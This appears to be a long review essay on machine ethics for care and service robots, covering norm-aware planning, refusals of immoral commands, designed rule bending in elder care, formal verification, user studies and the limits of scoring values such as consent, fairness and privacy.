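The team tested this with laser scans that a wheeled robot had recorded in a university building. Software used the scans to recognise whether the robot was in a corridor, lab, study room or washroom. In each place, the robot received the command "report occupants", which required it to make a noise to get people's attention, take a picture and then report. One norm forbade taking pictures in the washroom.

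The planner found the three-step plan everywhere except the washroom. In the washroom, it reported a conflict between taking a picture and being there, which the robot could use to explain a refusal. The command didn't mention pictures, so checking its wording alone would have missed the problem. A robot that checked only one step at a time could have made the noise and startled everyone before it stopped. Jackson and colleagues tested the planning but did not have the robot carry out the plans.

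Even this short norm is hard to write correctly. It refers to the robot's location, so it would allow a robot in the corridor to photograph people through the open washroom door. In the published code, the norm also forbids the robot from being in the washroom if it has already taken a picture. Unless something clears that record, the planner would reject a harmless plan to photograph the corridor and then enter the washroom to deliver towels.

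### Asking which immoral act you meant

A robot can imply that it would break a norm even if it never would. If someone tells it to punch "the student" when two students are present, many dialogue systems would ask which one before any moral check. People usually ask such a question only if the answer affects what they will do, so the robot appears willing to punch one of the students. According to Jackson and Williams, earlier studies found that such questions also made people watching more tolerant of the immoral act.

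A robot can simulate every possible meaning of a command before replying. Its response then depends on how many of those meanings are both permissible and feasible. In one demonstration of this approach, the robot must not destroy anything or fetch a fragile vase.

| Acceptable meanings | Command | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | "Get the notebook" (there are two) | Asks which notebook |
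| One | "Get the vase" (one is plastic, one fragile) | Says it assumes the plastic vase and gets it |
| None | "Destroy the notebook" | Explains why it can't destroy either |

Jackson and Williams tested the last kind of response with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. In each video, a man arrives at an office, learns that nobody else is in, decides he deserves a bonus and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. In one version, Pepper asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it replies that it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden. The researchers used videos because they thought it unethical to have participants make an immoral request themselves.

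They recruited 81 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and excluded one who failed an attention check. Each participant watched one video and answered questions on sliding scales. The results are Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 18.7 means the answers were 18.7 times as likely if the predicted difference was real as if there was none.

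| Effect of the refusal, compared with the question | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| Pepper seemed more intelligent | 797.6 |
| Pepper's response seemed more appropriate | 7,691.4 |
| Participants thought Pepper considered the theft less permissible | 12,924.4 |
| Participants themselves considered the theft less permissible | 18.7 |

All four results matched Jackson and Williams's predictions. The evidence is weakest for the effect on people's own moral views, though still strong by the usual standards.

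The experiment can't show why the refusal worked. The refusing robot avoided the misleading question, but it also told participants twice that stealing was forbidden. A third video, in which Pepper only said it didn't understand, would have separated the two effects. The experiment also didn't measure participants' views beforehand, so we can't tell whether the refusal strengthened the norm against stealing or the question weakened it. Jackson and Williams allow for both possibilities.

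Jackson and Williams's method also has practical limits. A command like "Take the thing to the place" could have thousands of meanings, too many to simulate or list. A blunt refusal may embarrass someone who meant no harm. When only one meaning is acceptable, the robot assumes the speaker intended it. This saves time with honest users, but they suggest that the robot ask for confirmation when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

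### The Bathroom Dilemma

Ramanayake and Nallur's *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023) deals with a rule that, unlike those discussed so far, a robot should sometimes break. Pro-social rule bending means deliberately breaking a rule to improve someone's welfare, as a human care worker might.

In the Bathroom Dilemma, a robot follows an elderly resident around her home and records her activities, so that others can detect signs of cognitive decline. She goes into the bathroom and tells the robot not to follow. She usually stays about 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5. If she stays much longer, the robot has to weigh her safety against her instruction, which protects her privacy. It can stay outside, go in or leave to recharge.

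Ramanayake and Nallur simulated three robots, each with an ethical governor, a layer of software that reviews the robot's candidate actions and recommends which to allow. The first robot follows the rules, including the resident's order. The second is utilitarian and adds up scores for her autonomy, her wellbeing and the robot's availability, which depends on its battery. The third can bend rules.

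The rule-bending governor looks up whether an action breaks a rule, calculates the same kinds of scores as the utilitarian robot, and compares the situation with stored cases that come with an expert opinion. It recommends breaking the rule only if the three most similar cases support this and the action fits the robot's "character", a set of numbers for how much it favours each value. Here wellbeing was set at 9 out of 10, and autonomy and availability at 3.

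The table converts the published time steps into minutes. The count appears to start when the simulation does, shortly before the resident reaches the bathroom.

| Situation | Rule-following | Utilitarian | Rule-bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| She comes out after 10 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| She comes out after 20 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at 21.5 minutes |
| She doesn't come out | Stays out | Goes in at 135.5 minutes | Goes in at 21.5 minutes |
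| She has had three earlier emergencies | Stays out | Goes in at 41 minutes | Goes in at 11.5 minutes |

The rule-bending robot did best when the resident needed help. It did worst when she was merely slow, because it broke her instruction for no benefit, as Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge. In a fifth case, where the battery was nearly empty, the utilitarian robot left to recharge at once, while the other two stayed near her until 13 minutes had passed.

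The comparison puts the other two robots at a disadvantage. The researchers deliberately gave the rule-following robot no rule about long absences, to reflect the incompleteness of real-life rules. One extra rule, such as "check after 20 minutes", would have changed its result.

The utilitarian robot's delay comes largely from the scores it was given. Going in disobeys her, so it scores −0.7 for autonomy and 0.7 for wellbeing, a total of 0. Staying out obeys her, so it scores 1 for autonomy and *W* for wellbeing, where *W* falls towards −1 the longer she is out of sight. On these two values alone, staying out can never score lower than going in. The battery score and some rounding presumably made the robot go in after two hours. If going in scored 1 for wellbeing, its total would be 0.3, and the robot would go in as soon as *W* fell below −0.7.

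False alarms would also be common. Ramanayake and Nallur consider a check suitable once a bathroom visit reaches 15 minutes, about one standard deviation above the average. If a resident's visits follow a normal distribution, about 16% of them last longer than that. If she uses the bathroom six times a day, the robot would check on her about once a day, nearly always unnecessarily, and she might reasonably prefer to accept the risk.

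None of the robots could knock or call through the door. Doing so would respect her instruction, and the robot would face the hard choice only if she didn't answer.

### Tuning a robot's character

Ramanayake and Nallur's 2024 design lets a care home adjust a care robot's character to the home's standards. The robot has to respond when a resident skips her medicine. Its rules require it to obey her and to report a missed dose, so it can log the missed dose without reporting it only by breaking the second rule.

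The character has settings for autonomy, wellbeing and willingness to take risks. If *C* is the setting for a value, the thresholds for breaking a rule are:

- Value the robot is promoting: score at least (10 − *C*)/10
- Other value: score at least (*C* − 10)/10

Logging a missed dose scores 0.5 for autonomy. This passes when autonomy is set at 8, where the threshold is 0.2, but fails when autonomy is set at 3, where the threshold is 0.7. The lowest wellbeing score the robot can accept is −0.7 when wellbeing is set at 3 and −0.1 when it is set at 9.

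The action must also stay within a risk limit of (e^(*r*/4.17) − 1)/10, where *r* is the risk setting. The limit is about 0.23 at a setting of 5 and 1.0 at a setting of 10. This doubling of the setting more than quadruples the risk the robot can accept, which a care-home manager adjusting it might not expect.

Ramanayake and Nallur compared four characters. In every simulation, the resident kept postponing or acknowledging reminders without taking the medicine.

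| Medicine | Favours autonomy, avoids risk | Favours autonomy, accepts risk | Moderate | Favours wellbeing, accepts risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, no earlier doses missed | Keeps reminding | Logs it after two more reminders | Logs it after two more reminders | Alerts care worker after one more reminder |
| Painkiller, two missed | Keeps reminding | Logs it after one more reminder | Keeps reminding | Alerts at once |
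| Blood pressure drug, none missed | Alerts after two more reminders | Alerts after two more reminders | Alerts after two more reminders | Alerts at once |
| Blood pressure drug, two missed | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |
| Insulin, none or two missed | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |

A robot's character affected its decision only when the danger was small or moderate. When a missed dose could be fatal, the stored cases supported the rule and all four robots called for help.

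Two ethicists rated the behaviours from 1 to 5, with an average of 4.1. The lowest rating, a 2, went to the moderate robot for endlessly reminding someone about a painkiller. The ethicists took each robot's character into account, so a high rating may mean only that the robot acted in line with its settings. One ethicist marked down two autonomy-favouring robots for alerting a care worker about the blood pressure drug, because this was out of character.

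The settings can't produce every combination a care home might want. Suppose a home wants the robot to send an alert immediately about missed painkillers but to wait before sending one about missed blood pressure drugs, perhaps because a resident is in severe pain without the painkillers. No character does both, because any setting strict enough for the painkillers is too strict for the blood pressure drugs. The home would have to change the stored cases or use a different model of character.

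### Conflicts, exceptions and the work of writing rules

Norms that are reasonable separately can be impossible to follow together. Suppose a designer adds a second norm to DIARC's washroom rule: when someone is lying on the floor, the robot must send a picture to a nurse. If the person is lying on the washroom floor, the first norm forbids taking the picture (¬*x*) and the second requires it (*x*). The planner can't satisfy both, so it finds no plan. It can report which norms conflict so that a programmer can revise them later, but this doesn't help the person on the floor.

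An exception to the first norm, such as "unless someone has fallen", would settle this case but need its own exceptions. A resident may be sitting on the floor to fix a pipe, or may have fallen but said clearly that she wants no pictures.

A robot can avoid some of this work by comparing a new situation with familiar ones. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) proposes this for a DIARC robot that brings someone a kitchen knife. Before approaching the person, the robot searches its memory for similar scenes.

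| Scene in memory | Acceptable | Similarity to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Someone surprises a person from behind and hits them with a baseball bat | No | 0.4465 |
| Someone surprises a person from behind with flowers | Yes | 0.4285 |
| Someone carrying a hot saucepan warns people while passing behind them | Yes | 0.2910 |

The closest match is the attack with the bat, so the robot changes its plan and speaks before approaching. The saucepan scene then becomes the closest match, and the robot goes ahead. Nobody had to write a rule about warning people when carrying knives. But the attack was a closer match than the flowers by only 0.018. If the scene had been described slightly differently, the flowers could have been the closest match, and the robot would have carried the knife up behind someone silently.

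Explicit rules are more predictable, but a robot may need a great many of them. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that adapting one self-driving car to local ethical standards would take nearly 200 rules, ranked in several ways, and a national public consultation. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs that could conflict, compared with the 36 pairs of operators that Essabri had to check by hand. A home robot does many more kinds of things than a car, so it may need even more rules. The nine systems that Hajdas reviewed avoided the problem by having only a limited set of pre-programmed behaviours.

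With stored cases, people judge examples instead of writing rules, which a care worker can do without programming. When the robot makes a bad decision, the care worker can use its log to find the cases that led to it and correct them. Each correction also affects similar situations, because the robot uses the same cases to decide those. For example, a care worker who changes the verdict on a missed painkiller would need to check how the robot now responds to a missed dose of blood pressure medication.

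## How these robots have been tested

A care worker who corrects one stored case needs a way to check that the correction hasn't made the robot worse at handling others. Software teams usually keep a set of test problems for this purpose, and teams that share a set can compare their programs. Hajdas found no shared benchmark or measure among the nine implementations he reviewed at Delft in 2025.

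### Nine systems on nine architectures

Hajdas searched five databases for papers that mention morals or ethics along with cognitive architectures in general, or with ACT-R, Soar or LIDA by name. He added eight papers from earlier searches, then screened them all by title, abstract and full text until nine were left. Three of the nine systems model how people make moral judgements, and the other six are artificial agents meant to behave well.

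| Architecture | What the system does | How the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|
| CLARION | Rates actions in trolley problems | Compared its ratings and speed with people's |
| eBICA | Hits, yields to, greets or ignores others | Compared all-virtual groups with groups that included people |
| MONE | Eats or leaves someone else's apple | Counted the thefts and compared the results with brain research |
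| ACT-R | Talks to people about COVID-19 rules | Gave users a questionnaire |
| DIARC | Photographs a room's occupants | Checked that it refused in the washroom |
| LIDA | Feeds one patient or answers another's call | Reported no evaluation beyond the simulation |
| Soar | Obeys, partly obeys or refuses food requests | Checked that it chose the highest score |
| ARCADIA | Carries a green key past a tempting yellow one | Checked that it kept the green key |
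| Cogent | Decides on a drone strike that may kill civilians | Inspected its reasoning on a screen |

Some of the pre-programmed choices are moral only because researchers labelled them that way. For example, ARCADIA's agent resists temptation by leaving alone a yellow key that the researchers labelled immoral. Only MONE changed its moral behaviour through learning.

No architecture appears twice among the nine robots Hajdas selected. He takes this as a sign that the field is young and that teams don't build on one another's work, though he could not tell whether they chose an architecture for its strengths or because they already knew it. The lack of repeats also partly reflects his selection, which omits Dori, another robot that runs on Soar, and the DIARC robot that handles ambiguous commands.

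Hajdas called the architectures "conditionally suitable" because people can follow the reasoning even in small demonstrations, but he wants larger systems and standard tests before anyone judges their real-world use. His measure of suitability includes the researchers' attitudes to their own results, but their optimism about systems they built is weak evidence. He also found that many of the agents did no better than existing programs without a cognitive architecture.

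Hajdas was a bachelor's student who worked on the review alone for ten weeks and did not verify the studies' claims. He excluded systems that use neural networks, so his conclusion doesn't cover robots that rely on language models. He also had no second reviewer whose disagreement could reveal doubtful cases. When Tolmeijer and colleagues had two philosophers and a computer scientist classify the ethical theory behind each machine, the three still couldn't agree on four papers after several rounds.

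### Four questions

"The robot behaved ethically in tests" can mean at least four things, and a robot can pass on one and fail on another.

| Question | Usual evidence | What may still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program do what its designers specified? | Proofs and scripted scenarios | The specification |
| Does it match human judgement? | Comparison with people's answers | The people's judgement, or the choice of people |
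| Do users accept it? | Questionnaires | Users may like a harmful decision |
| Does it act well in an actual home? | Long trials with residents | Rare events that never came up |

A robot that brings a user with diabetes every cola she asks for could meet its specification and delight her while damaging her health.

### Proving that a program follows its rules

A model checker explores every situation that can arise in a simplified model of a program, rather than only some situations as an ordinary test does, and checks whether any of them breaks a stated property. Dennis and colleagues used one on a rewritten version of the e-puck software, which tries to keep two "people" from falling into a hole. They replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid. The robot could move to any square in one step, and at each step each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

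Dennis and colleagues used a model checker to prove that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that nobody falls, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person. They therefore proved the narrower property that if the robot believes a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that the person has fallen.

They also calculated that, in the grid, the first person never falls and the second falls 72% of the time. The physical robots had done much worse.

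| | At least one person saved | Both saved |
|---|---|---|
| Grid model | 100% | 28% |
| Physical e-pucks | 58% | 9% |

Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can cross the whole arena in a single step. A proof about the grid does not reliably predict what the e-puck will do.

The researchers then checked the decision software on its own, without an environment. It had to choose among four actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the person falls, the robot falls, the person hits something, and the robot hits something. Across the four actions, that makes 2^16, or 65,536, combinations. In all of them, the software chose an action that would lead to the person falling into the hole only if every other action would too.

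This result holds in any room, but it covers only predicted outcomes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will be safe, the software may let her fall even though the proof still holds. Dennis and colleagues also assume that someone else has already set the order of priorities. If a programmer put the robot ahead of the person, the same method could prove that the robot always saves itself first. The software also judges an outcome equally bad in every context, which they consider too simple for conflicts between privacy and reporting in the home.

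Bremner and colleagues wrote the decision module of a NAO robot as explicit logical rules and built a tool that automatically translates those rules for a model checker. They then checked three properties based on Asimov's laws.

| Law | What must be true of the task the robot chooses |
|---|---|
| First | No other task is better for the human's safety |
| Second | If another task follows the order better, the chosen task is safer for the human |
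| Third | If another task is safer for the robot, the chosen task is safer for the human or follows the order better |

The published formula for the first law appears to swap the two tasks. Read literally, it forbids the robot to choose a task because that task is safer for the human. This is presumably a misprint, since the program would have failed such a check. But a model checker can't detect a badly written property if the program satisfies it, so someone has to read the formulas as carefully as the code.

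The checking soon became slow.

| Tasks to choose from | Situations in the model | Time for each law |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three, without assumptions | Too many to finish | Stopped after a week |
| Three, with assumptions | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The assumptions rule out circular comparisons, in which task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3, and task 3 beats task 1. In that case no task is best, so the robot selects none. When the researchers first used the model checker to try to prove that the robot always selects a task, it quickly found such a counterexample. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue informally that real distances can't form such a circle, because if *x* is closer to the danger than *y*, and *y* is closer than *z*, then *x* is closer than *z*.

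In the experiments, however, the robot sometimes compared five tasks, two from its ordinary controller and three from its planner, while the check covered at most three. This gap may well be harmless, because the robot compares tasks in pairs, and if those comparisons are consistent there is always a best task. A short proof by hand could probably cover the unchecked cases.

The proof also does not cover the thresholds that designers choose, such as the safety margin of 1.5 metres, which Bremner and colleagues lowered to 1 metre for one experiment in their small arena. The three properties would still hold if the margin were ten centimetres. The proof does not cover the robot's predictions of walking times either. These were inaccurate enough that the robot sometimes reached the "human" from the side instead of waiting in its path, but frequent replanning made up for the error.

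The researchers accept that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world. They aim instead to prove that it acts for the right reasons, given what it believes. They also suggest running a monitor alongside the robot to detect when an assumption behind the proof fails. For a care robot, the monitor could be as useful as the proof, because it could call a person when the robot enters a situation nobody has checked.

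### Matching people's judgements

In *Two Models of Moral Judgment*, Bretz and Sun (2018) compared programs with people, rather than with a specification as a proof does. They used CLARION, a cognitive architecture that combines implicit processes, such as habits and hunches, with explicit reasoning and also represents a person's motives.

Researchers built two models of how people judge trolley problems. In one variant of the problem, someone pushes a person onto the tracks, and in another, pressing a button has the same effect from a distance.

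- The first model follows a theory of conflict between emotion and reason. A fast emotional response says that the act is wrong, while slower reasoning adds up the lives saved.
- The second model drops this strict division. Implicit and explicit processes work together, and the person's motives influence both.

Each model rated how permissible an action was, and Bretz and Sun compared its ratings and speed with those of human participants. According to Hajdas, the first model reproduced part of the human pattern but failed on the impersonal dilemmas, such as the one with the button. The second reproduced all the main features. *Two Models of Moral Judgment* also reports that the motivational theory explains a wider range of data than the results first used to support the conflict theory.

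This is good evidence about which theory describes people better, but a more detailed model often has more settings to adjust, which makes it easier to fit known results. Predicting new judgements would be a harder test.

A model's match with human judgement is much weaker evidence about how a robot should act than about how people judge, because the model succeeds when it reproduces people's mistakes along with their insights. If nurses tend to answer the loudest resident first, an accurate model of nurses will do the same, even when a quieter resident has had a stroke.

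Designers can still use human data if they ask people what the robot ought to do, not just what those people would do themselves. The ASIMOV benchmark for language models does something similar with its human labels. None of the nine systems in the Delft review had a comparable set of cases.

### What users think

Hajdas reviewed six artificial agents and found a dedicated validation study for only one, a storytelling robot built on ACT-R. The researchers tested it as an animated figure on a website because of pandemic restrictions. The figure asked users what they knew about COVID-19 and whether they would follow the rules, then gave them facts or arguments to suit their answers.

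The robot's ethical design was based on open-mindedness, a concept from virtue ethics. The robot asked the user to imagine being allergic to the material in masks. Only the open-minded version then suggested alternatives, such as keeping a distance and washing hands often. The program assigned each user one of the two versions at random, which makes for a better comparison than most tests in this field have made.

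The researchers counted 63 participants, 23 men and 40 women, although Hajdas gives the number as 64. They recruited volunteers mainly through Facebook groups and WhatsApp contacts. Afterwards, the participants answered questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Question | Average |
|---|---|
| How good was the interaction? | 8.79 |
| Would such a system help to raise awareness? | 7.65 |
| Would a physical robot help with this? | 6.57 |
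| Did imagining the allergy help you reconsider your views? (open-minded version) | Above 7.5 |

The researchers concluded that the story made people reconsider their views when the robot was also open-minded. But only four participants had objected to masks and seven to the vaccine, so most had little room to move towards the robot's position. A high score could also mean that a supporter of the rules had become more sympathetic to people who can't wear a mask. With so few sceptics, it is hard to tell which of the robot's arguments worked on them.

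The study didn't show whether ACT-R suited the task, since a simple chatbot with the same script might have scored just as well. Persuasiveness is also an awkward measure of ethics, because a robot that talked people out of a vaccine they needed could score well too.

The experiment in which Pepper refused to steal a cash box also measured people's reactions, but the participants watched a video and had nothing at stake. A resident whose robot refuses her request every evening may come to feel differently.

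### Evidence from homes

None of the studies described so far reports testing a robot's ethical decisions in someone's home, so they give no direct evidence on the fourth question.

A home trial would reveal things the other methods miss, such as whether a resident starts hiding her snacks or switches the robot off after the tenth reminder. But unless it were very large, it would reveal little about rare emergencies. A robot that misses 1% of emergencies still has about a 5% chance of handling 300 in a row without a miss (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). If each resident has one emergency a year, researchers would need 300 homes for a year, without a single miss, to be reasonably confident that the robot misses fewer than 1 in 100.

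Staged emergencies could supply some of these cases. Researchers could also start with a trial in which a human carer makes the decisions and the robot only records what it would have done. A bad choice by the robot would then put nobody at risk, but the trial couldn't show how residents react to the robot's choices.

### Testing the scores themselves

The 2017 food agent passed its test by choosing its highest-scoring response, which any greedy robot must do. Let *U* be any set of scores and *a*\* the response that a greedy robot selects. Then, for every available response *a*:

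U(a\*) ≥ U(a)

This is true by the definition of a greedy choice, whatever numbers *U* contains. The cake robot passes the check with a harm weight of 1, 2 or 15, although it brings the cake, offers fruit or refuses depending on the weight. The check would catch some programming errors, such as leaving a robot on Soar's default policy, which often picks a lower-scoring option. But passing it is no reason to prefer one set of scores to another.

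Researchers need to test the scores against independent answers. They could ask residents, carers and dietitians to write 200 food requests that the robot's designers haven't seen. Many of these should be harmless, because otherwise a robot that refuses everything would seem careful. Other people from the same groups would then decide what the robot should do in each case, without knowing what it chose. These judges need to include residents, who have to live with the result.

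The robot should also compete with simpler programs. Suppose that these were the results:

| Program | Matches the judges' majority |
|---|---|
| Always bring what the person asks for | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Offer an alternative if the food conflicts with the health record | 164 of 200 (82%) |
| Add up utility scores | 170 of 200 (85%) |

The utility robot scores 85%, but it beats a single if-then rule by only six cases. Suppose that only the utility robot is right in 16 cases and only the rule is right in 10. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three. The designers would then have little reason to prefer the utility robot to the rule, which is easier to explain and has no weights to set.

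Counting how often the robot matches the judges treats all mistakes alike, so the researchers should also ask the judges how serious each mistake is. Offering a sugary drink once to someone whose blood sugar is dangerously high is worse than offering fruit needlessly ten times. The researchers should also record how often the judges disagree. If two judges give the same answer only 85% of the time, nobody should expect the robot to match a third judge much more often.

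Finally, the researchers can rerun all the cases with different weights. If the designers chose a harm weight of 2, the researchers could try values from 1 to 4. If the robot changes only 3 of its 200 answers, its behaviour doesn't depend much on the exact weight. If it changes 60, the designers need to justify the weight they chose, and they can use the changed cases to decide what to ask residents. They would then need new cases for the next test, because a weight adjusted to fit the first 200 will do well on them.

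## What the architectures leave out of moral reasoning

A robot could match the judges on all 200 food requests and still do badly in a home. In the test, somebody has already decided that each request raises a moral question and has usually listed the possible answers, but in a home the robot has to do both itself. Most of the robots described so far can't, and they lack other parts of moral reasoning too. A better program could fill some of these gaps, but critics argue that no program could fill others. If the critics are right about any of them, designers have a reason to leave some decisions to people.

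### Noticing the moral question

Suppose a resident is on the telephone with a fraudster and asks her robot to read out the number on her bank card. The robot has rules about food, medicine and falls, but none about bank cards, so it treats the request as an ordinary reading task and reads the number aloud. Different harm weights would not help, because the robot never compares any options.

Scheutz sets this problem aside to concentrate on choosing an action, but he notes that gathering information can be a moral choice. His example is a military vehicle that endangers its wounded passengers by driving into enemy territory to see whether a rescue is possible. A care robot that opens a bathroom door to see whether someone has fallen faces a milder version of the same problem.

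The robot's list of options may also be too short. In Scheutz's painkiller dilemma, the robot can give the drug or withhold it. A human carer might also ring a pharmacist from a neighbour's phone or fetch a hot-water bottle. Either could be better than the two listed actions.

Language models offer the best partial remedy, since they can flag a suspicious call and suggest options that nobody wrote down. But Soar starts to deliberate only at an impasse, and the request to read the card aloud doesn't cause one, because the robot has an operator for reading aloud and nothing counts against using it. The designer would have to run the language model's check on every request, which would take time and cause false alarms whenever the resident ordered something by phone.

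The critics' stronger claim comes from moral particularism, the view that morality isn't a set of strict principles to apply to cases. If the critics are right, no list of warning signs could be complete. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, accepts that a general moral problem solver may be impossible, but thinks rules can cover enough of a limited domain. This is more reassuring for a medicine dispenser, which has a narrow task, than for a robot that does whatever a resident asks.

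### Consent and paternalism

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) describes an older person at home who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, to show how hard it is to say what a good robot would do. Bringing the wine may damage the person's health, but refusing would be paternalistic because it interferes with their choice for their own good.

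The cake robot's formula assigns a number to obedience but does not represent consent. Suppose two residents with diabetes ask for cake. One knows the risk and has planned her insulin around the cake. The other has dementia and has forgotten that she ate two slices an hour ago. With a harm weight of 2, the robot offers them both fruit. It should probably bring the first resident her cake and gently distract the second.

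A designer could treat consent as a condition instead:

1. The robot mentions the risk once.
2. If the resident understands it and still wants the cake, the rule that subtracts points for harm to her stops applying.
3. Harm to anyone else still counts.

In Soar, this would take one extra condition on the harm rule. Determining whether she understands is much harder, and the answer can change with the time of day and the decision. Someone may be able to choose her lunch but not manage her savings. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 248 publications on robots in the care of older people and found no settled answer on who should decide for people with cognitive impairments, or on when a robot may act without consent to protect someone.

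A competent adult's right to refuse help is usually stronger than her right to receive whatever she asks for. If a robot won't pour her wine, she can still pour it herself, unless the robot also takes the bottle away. But if she can't get out of her chair and needs the robot to reach the bottle, its refusal has the same effect as taking the bottle away. A robot deciding whether to refuse should therefore consider her mobility as well as how much she has drunk.

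Misselhorn argues that it is paternalistic for experts alone to decide what matters in someone's care. The Andersons have since tried adding public opinion to the experts' views, but she points out that the user would then face the majority as well as the experts. The care module she proposes, which she now calls a "moral avatar", would let the user override any decision. This would protect the wine drinker but, without exceptions, would also let a resident in pain override the limit on her tablets.

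Whether people feel interfered with may depend on the kind of machine as well as on what it does. Pemberton, Mehandjiev and Carter (2026), in *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, interviewed 13 older adults who had tried a simulated smart home in virtual reality. Participants saw a robotic cat and the Alexa speaker as something like pets, but saw humanoid robots as wardens that watched over them. The sample is tiny, but the finding suggests that a reminder that feels friendly from one device could feel like supervision from another.

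### Who keeps losing

Suppose Ruth and Sam both want help getting dressed at eight, and their care home's robot can help only one of them on time. Prompt help is worth 6 to Ruth and 5 to Sam, and late help is worth 0. A robot that maximises each morning's total will go to Ruth first every day. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, but Sam is late for breakfast every day for a month.

If prompt help were worth 5 each to Ruth and Sam, every rota would total 150 over 30 days, whether the robot took turns or always left Sam until last. A robot using Soar's "first" policy would leave him until last all month if Ruth's name came first in its list.

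A designer can give more weight to people who have received less. If *R* and *S* are the benefits that Ruth and Sam have received so far, one way is to maximise the sum of their square roots:

W = √R + √S

Under this formula, raising someone's benefit from 0 to 25 adds 5 to the score, but raising it from 100 to 125 adds about 1.2. A stricter rule maximises the benefit of whoever has least. The table shows the best month under each rule when prompt help is worth 6 to Ruth and 5 to Sam.

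| Rule | Mornings Ruth goes first | Mornings Sam goes first | Ruth's benefit | Sam's benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 30 | 0 | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Sum of square roots | 16 | 14 | 96 | 70 | 166 |
| Most for the worst-off | 14 | 16 | 84 | 80 | 164 |

Both fairer rules reduce the total benefit somewhat and require a record of earlier mornings, which Soar's episodic memory could supply. They also require Ruth's and Sam's points to be comparable. Unfair distribution therefore comes mainly from a gap in existing programs, though someone still has to choose which rule to use.

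Misselhorn suggests giving each person their own robot when one would otherwise have to care for several people. That would end the competition between Ruth and Sam, but people would then compete to get a robot. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 298 people with experience of health care in the United States, Mexico and Chile. When discussing fairness, participants in Mexico and Chile mostly asked who could afford the robots, while those in the United States worried more about biased algorithms. Better scoring might reduce the bias, but it can't help a patient whose hospital has no robot.

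### Values without a common scale

A camera in a resident's bedroom would detect a fall sooner but reduce her privacy. Suppose she thinks it over and can't say that either option is better. The supplier then takes one euro off the camera's monthly price, and she is still undecided. If the two options had been equally good, even this small improvement would have made the camera the better choice, so they weren't equal, and neither was better.

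No pair of scores can represent her view. For any two numbers *x* and *y*, either *x* > *y*, *x* = *y* or *x* < *y*, and she has rejected all three. Philosophers call values like these incommensurable. A sceptic would reply that she does place an exact value on her privacy but hasn't worked it out yet. An observer would find it hard to tell which explanation is right, but the robot has no number it can rely on in either case.

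Misselhorn doubts that a robot can weigh privacy, dignity and health against one another. She notes that the Utilibot would collect medical data about its user and the user's family without considering privacy. She also thinks some benefits should never count. For example, a robot shouldn't help a resident insult a neighbour, even if doing so would make him feel better.

A designer can keep a separate score for each value and discard an option only if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. If several options remain, Soar can leave them without numeric preferences, which causes a tie impasse, during which the robot can ask the resident. Asking works well for decisions that can wait, such as whether to install a camera. In an emergency, the robot would need a default that the resident had agreed to earlier.

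Even a separate score for dignity would need to vary from person to person. Some caregivers told Londoño and colleagues that patients might feel a loss of dignity if a machine moved them. Others thought a machine would spare patients the embarrassment of depending on another person. Incommensurable values, if they exist, limit in principle what any single score can capture, but a robot can still narrow the options and ask a person to choose.

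### Uncertainty about the right theory

A resident with dementia asks whether her husband, who died years ago, is coming to tea. The robot could go along with her belief that he is alive, tell her the truth or suggest looking at photographs of him. A welfare-based theory may favour the comforting lie, which a duty-based theory may forbid. Leineweber and colleagues list deception for the patient's benefit among the unsettled questions. Yet Chen and colleagues' robot, for example, needs someone to choose one theory's cases before it starts.

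One proposal is to treat moral theories like uncertain outcomes. If P(*t*) is the probability that theory *t* is correct and S_t(*a*) is the score it gives to action *a*, the robot chooses the action with the highest value of:

V(a) = Σ_t P(t) · S_t(a)

In this invented example, the designer thinks the welfare theory is 60% likely to be correct and the duty theory 40%.

| Action | Welfare theory | Duty theory | Combined | Combined, duty scores ÷ 10 | Combined, duty scores × 10 |
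|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go along with her | 4 | −10 | −1.6 | **2.0** | −37.6 |
| Tell the truth | −2 | 5 | 0.8 | −1.0 | **18.8** |
| Suggest the photographs | 3 | 1 | **2.2** | 1.84 | 5.8 |

If the robot followed only the more likely theory, it would lie. Using the combined score, it chooses the photographs, which are acceptable under both theories but not ranked first under either. A tactful carer would often do the same.

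The last two columns show the weakness of the method. Multiplying all the duty scores by the same number doesn't change what the duty theory recommends, but depending on the number, it can lead the robot to choose any of the three actions. The theories don't specify how to compare their scores. A designer could rescale each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1, which again selects the photographs. But this assumes that every decision matters as much under one theory as under the other, whether the robot is deciding whether to lie about a death or which biscuits to choose.

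Misselhorn draws a different lesson from disagreement. She cites the philosopher John Rawls, who listed reasons why even careful people reach different moral conclusions. For example, they weigh the same evidence differently, partly because of their experience of life. She concludes that people have a right to make their own moral decisions, especially when they are the ones mainly affected. An uncertain robot should therefore ask the resident. The woman waiting for her husband may not be able to answer, but she might have left instructions earlier, or her family might know what she would have wanted.

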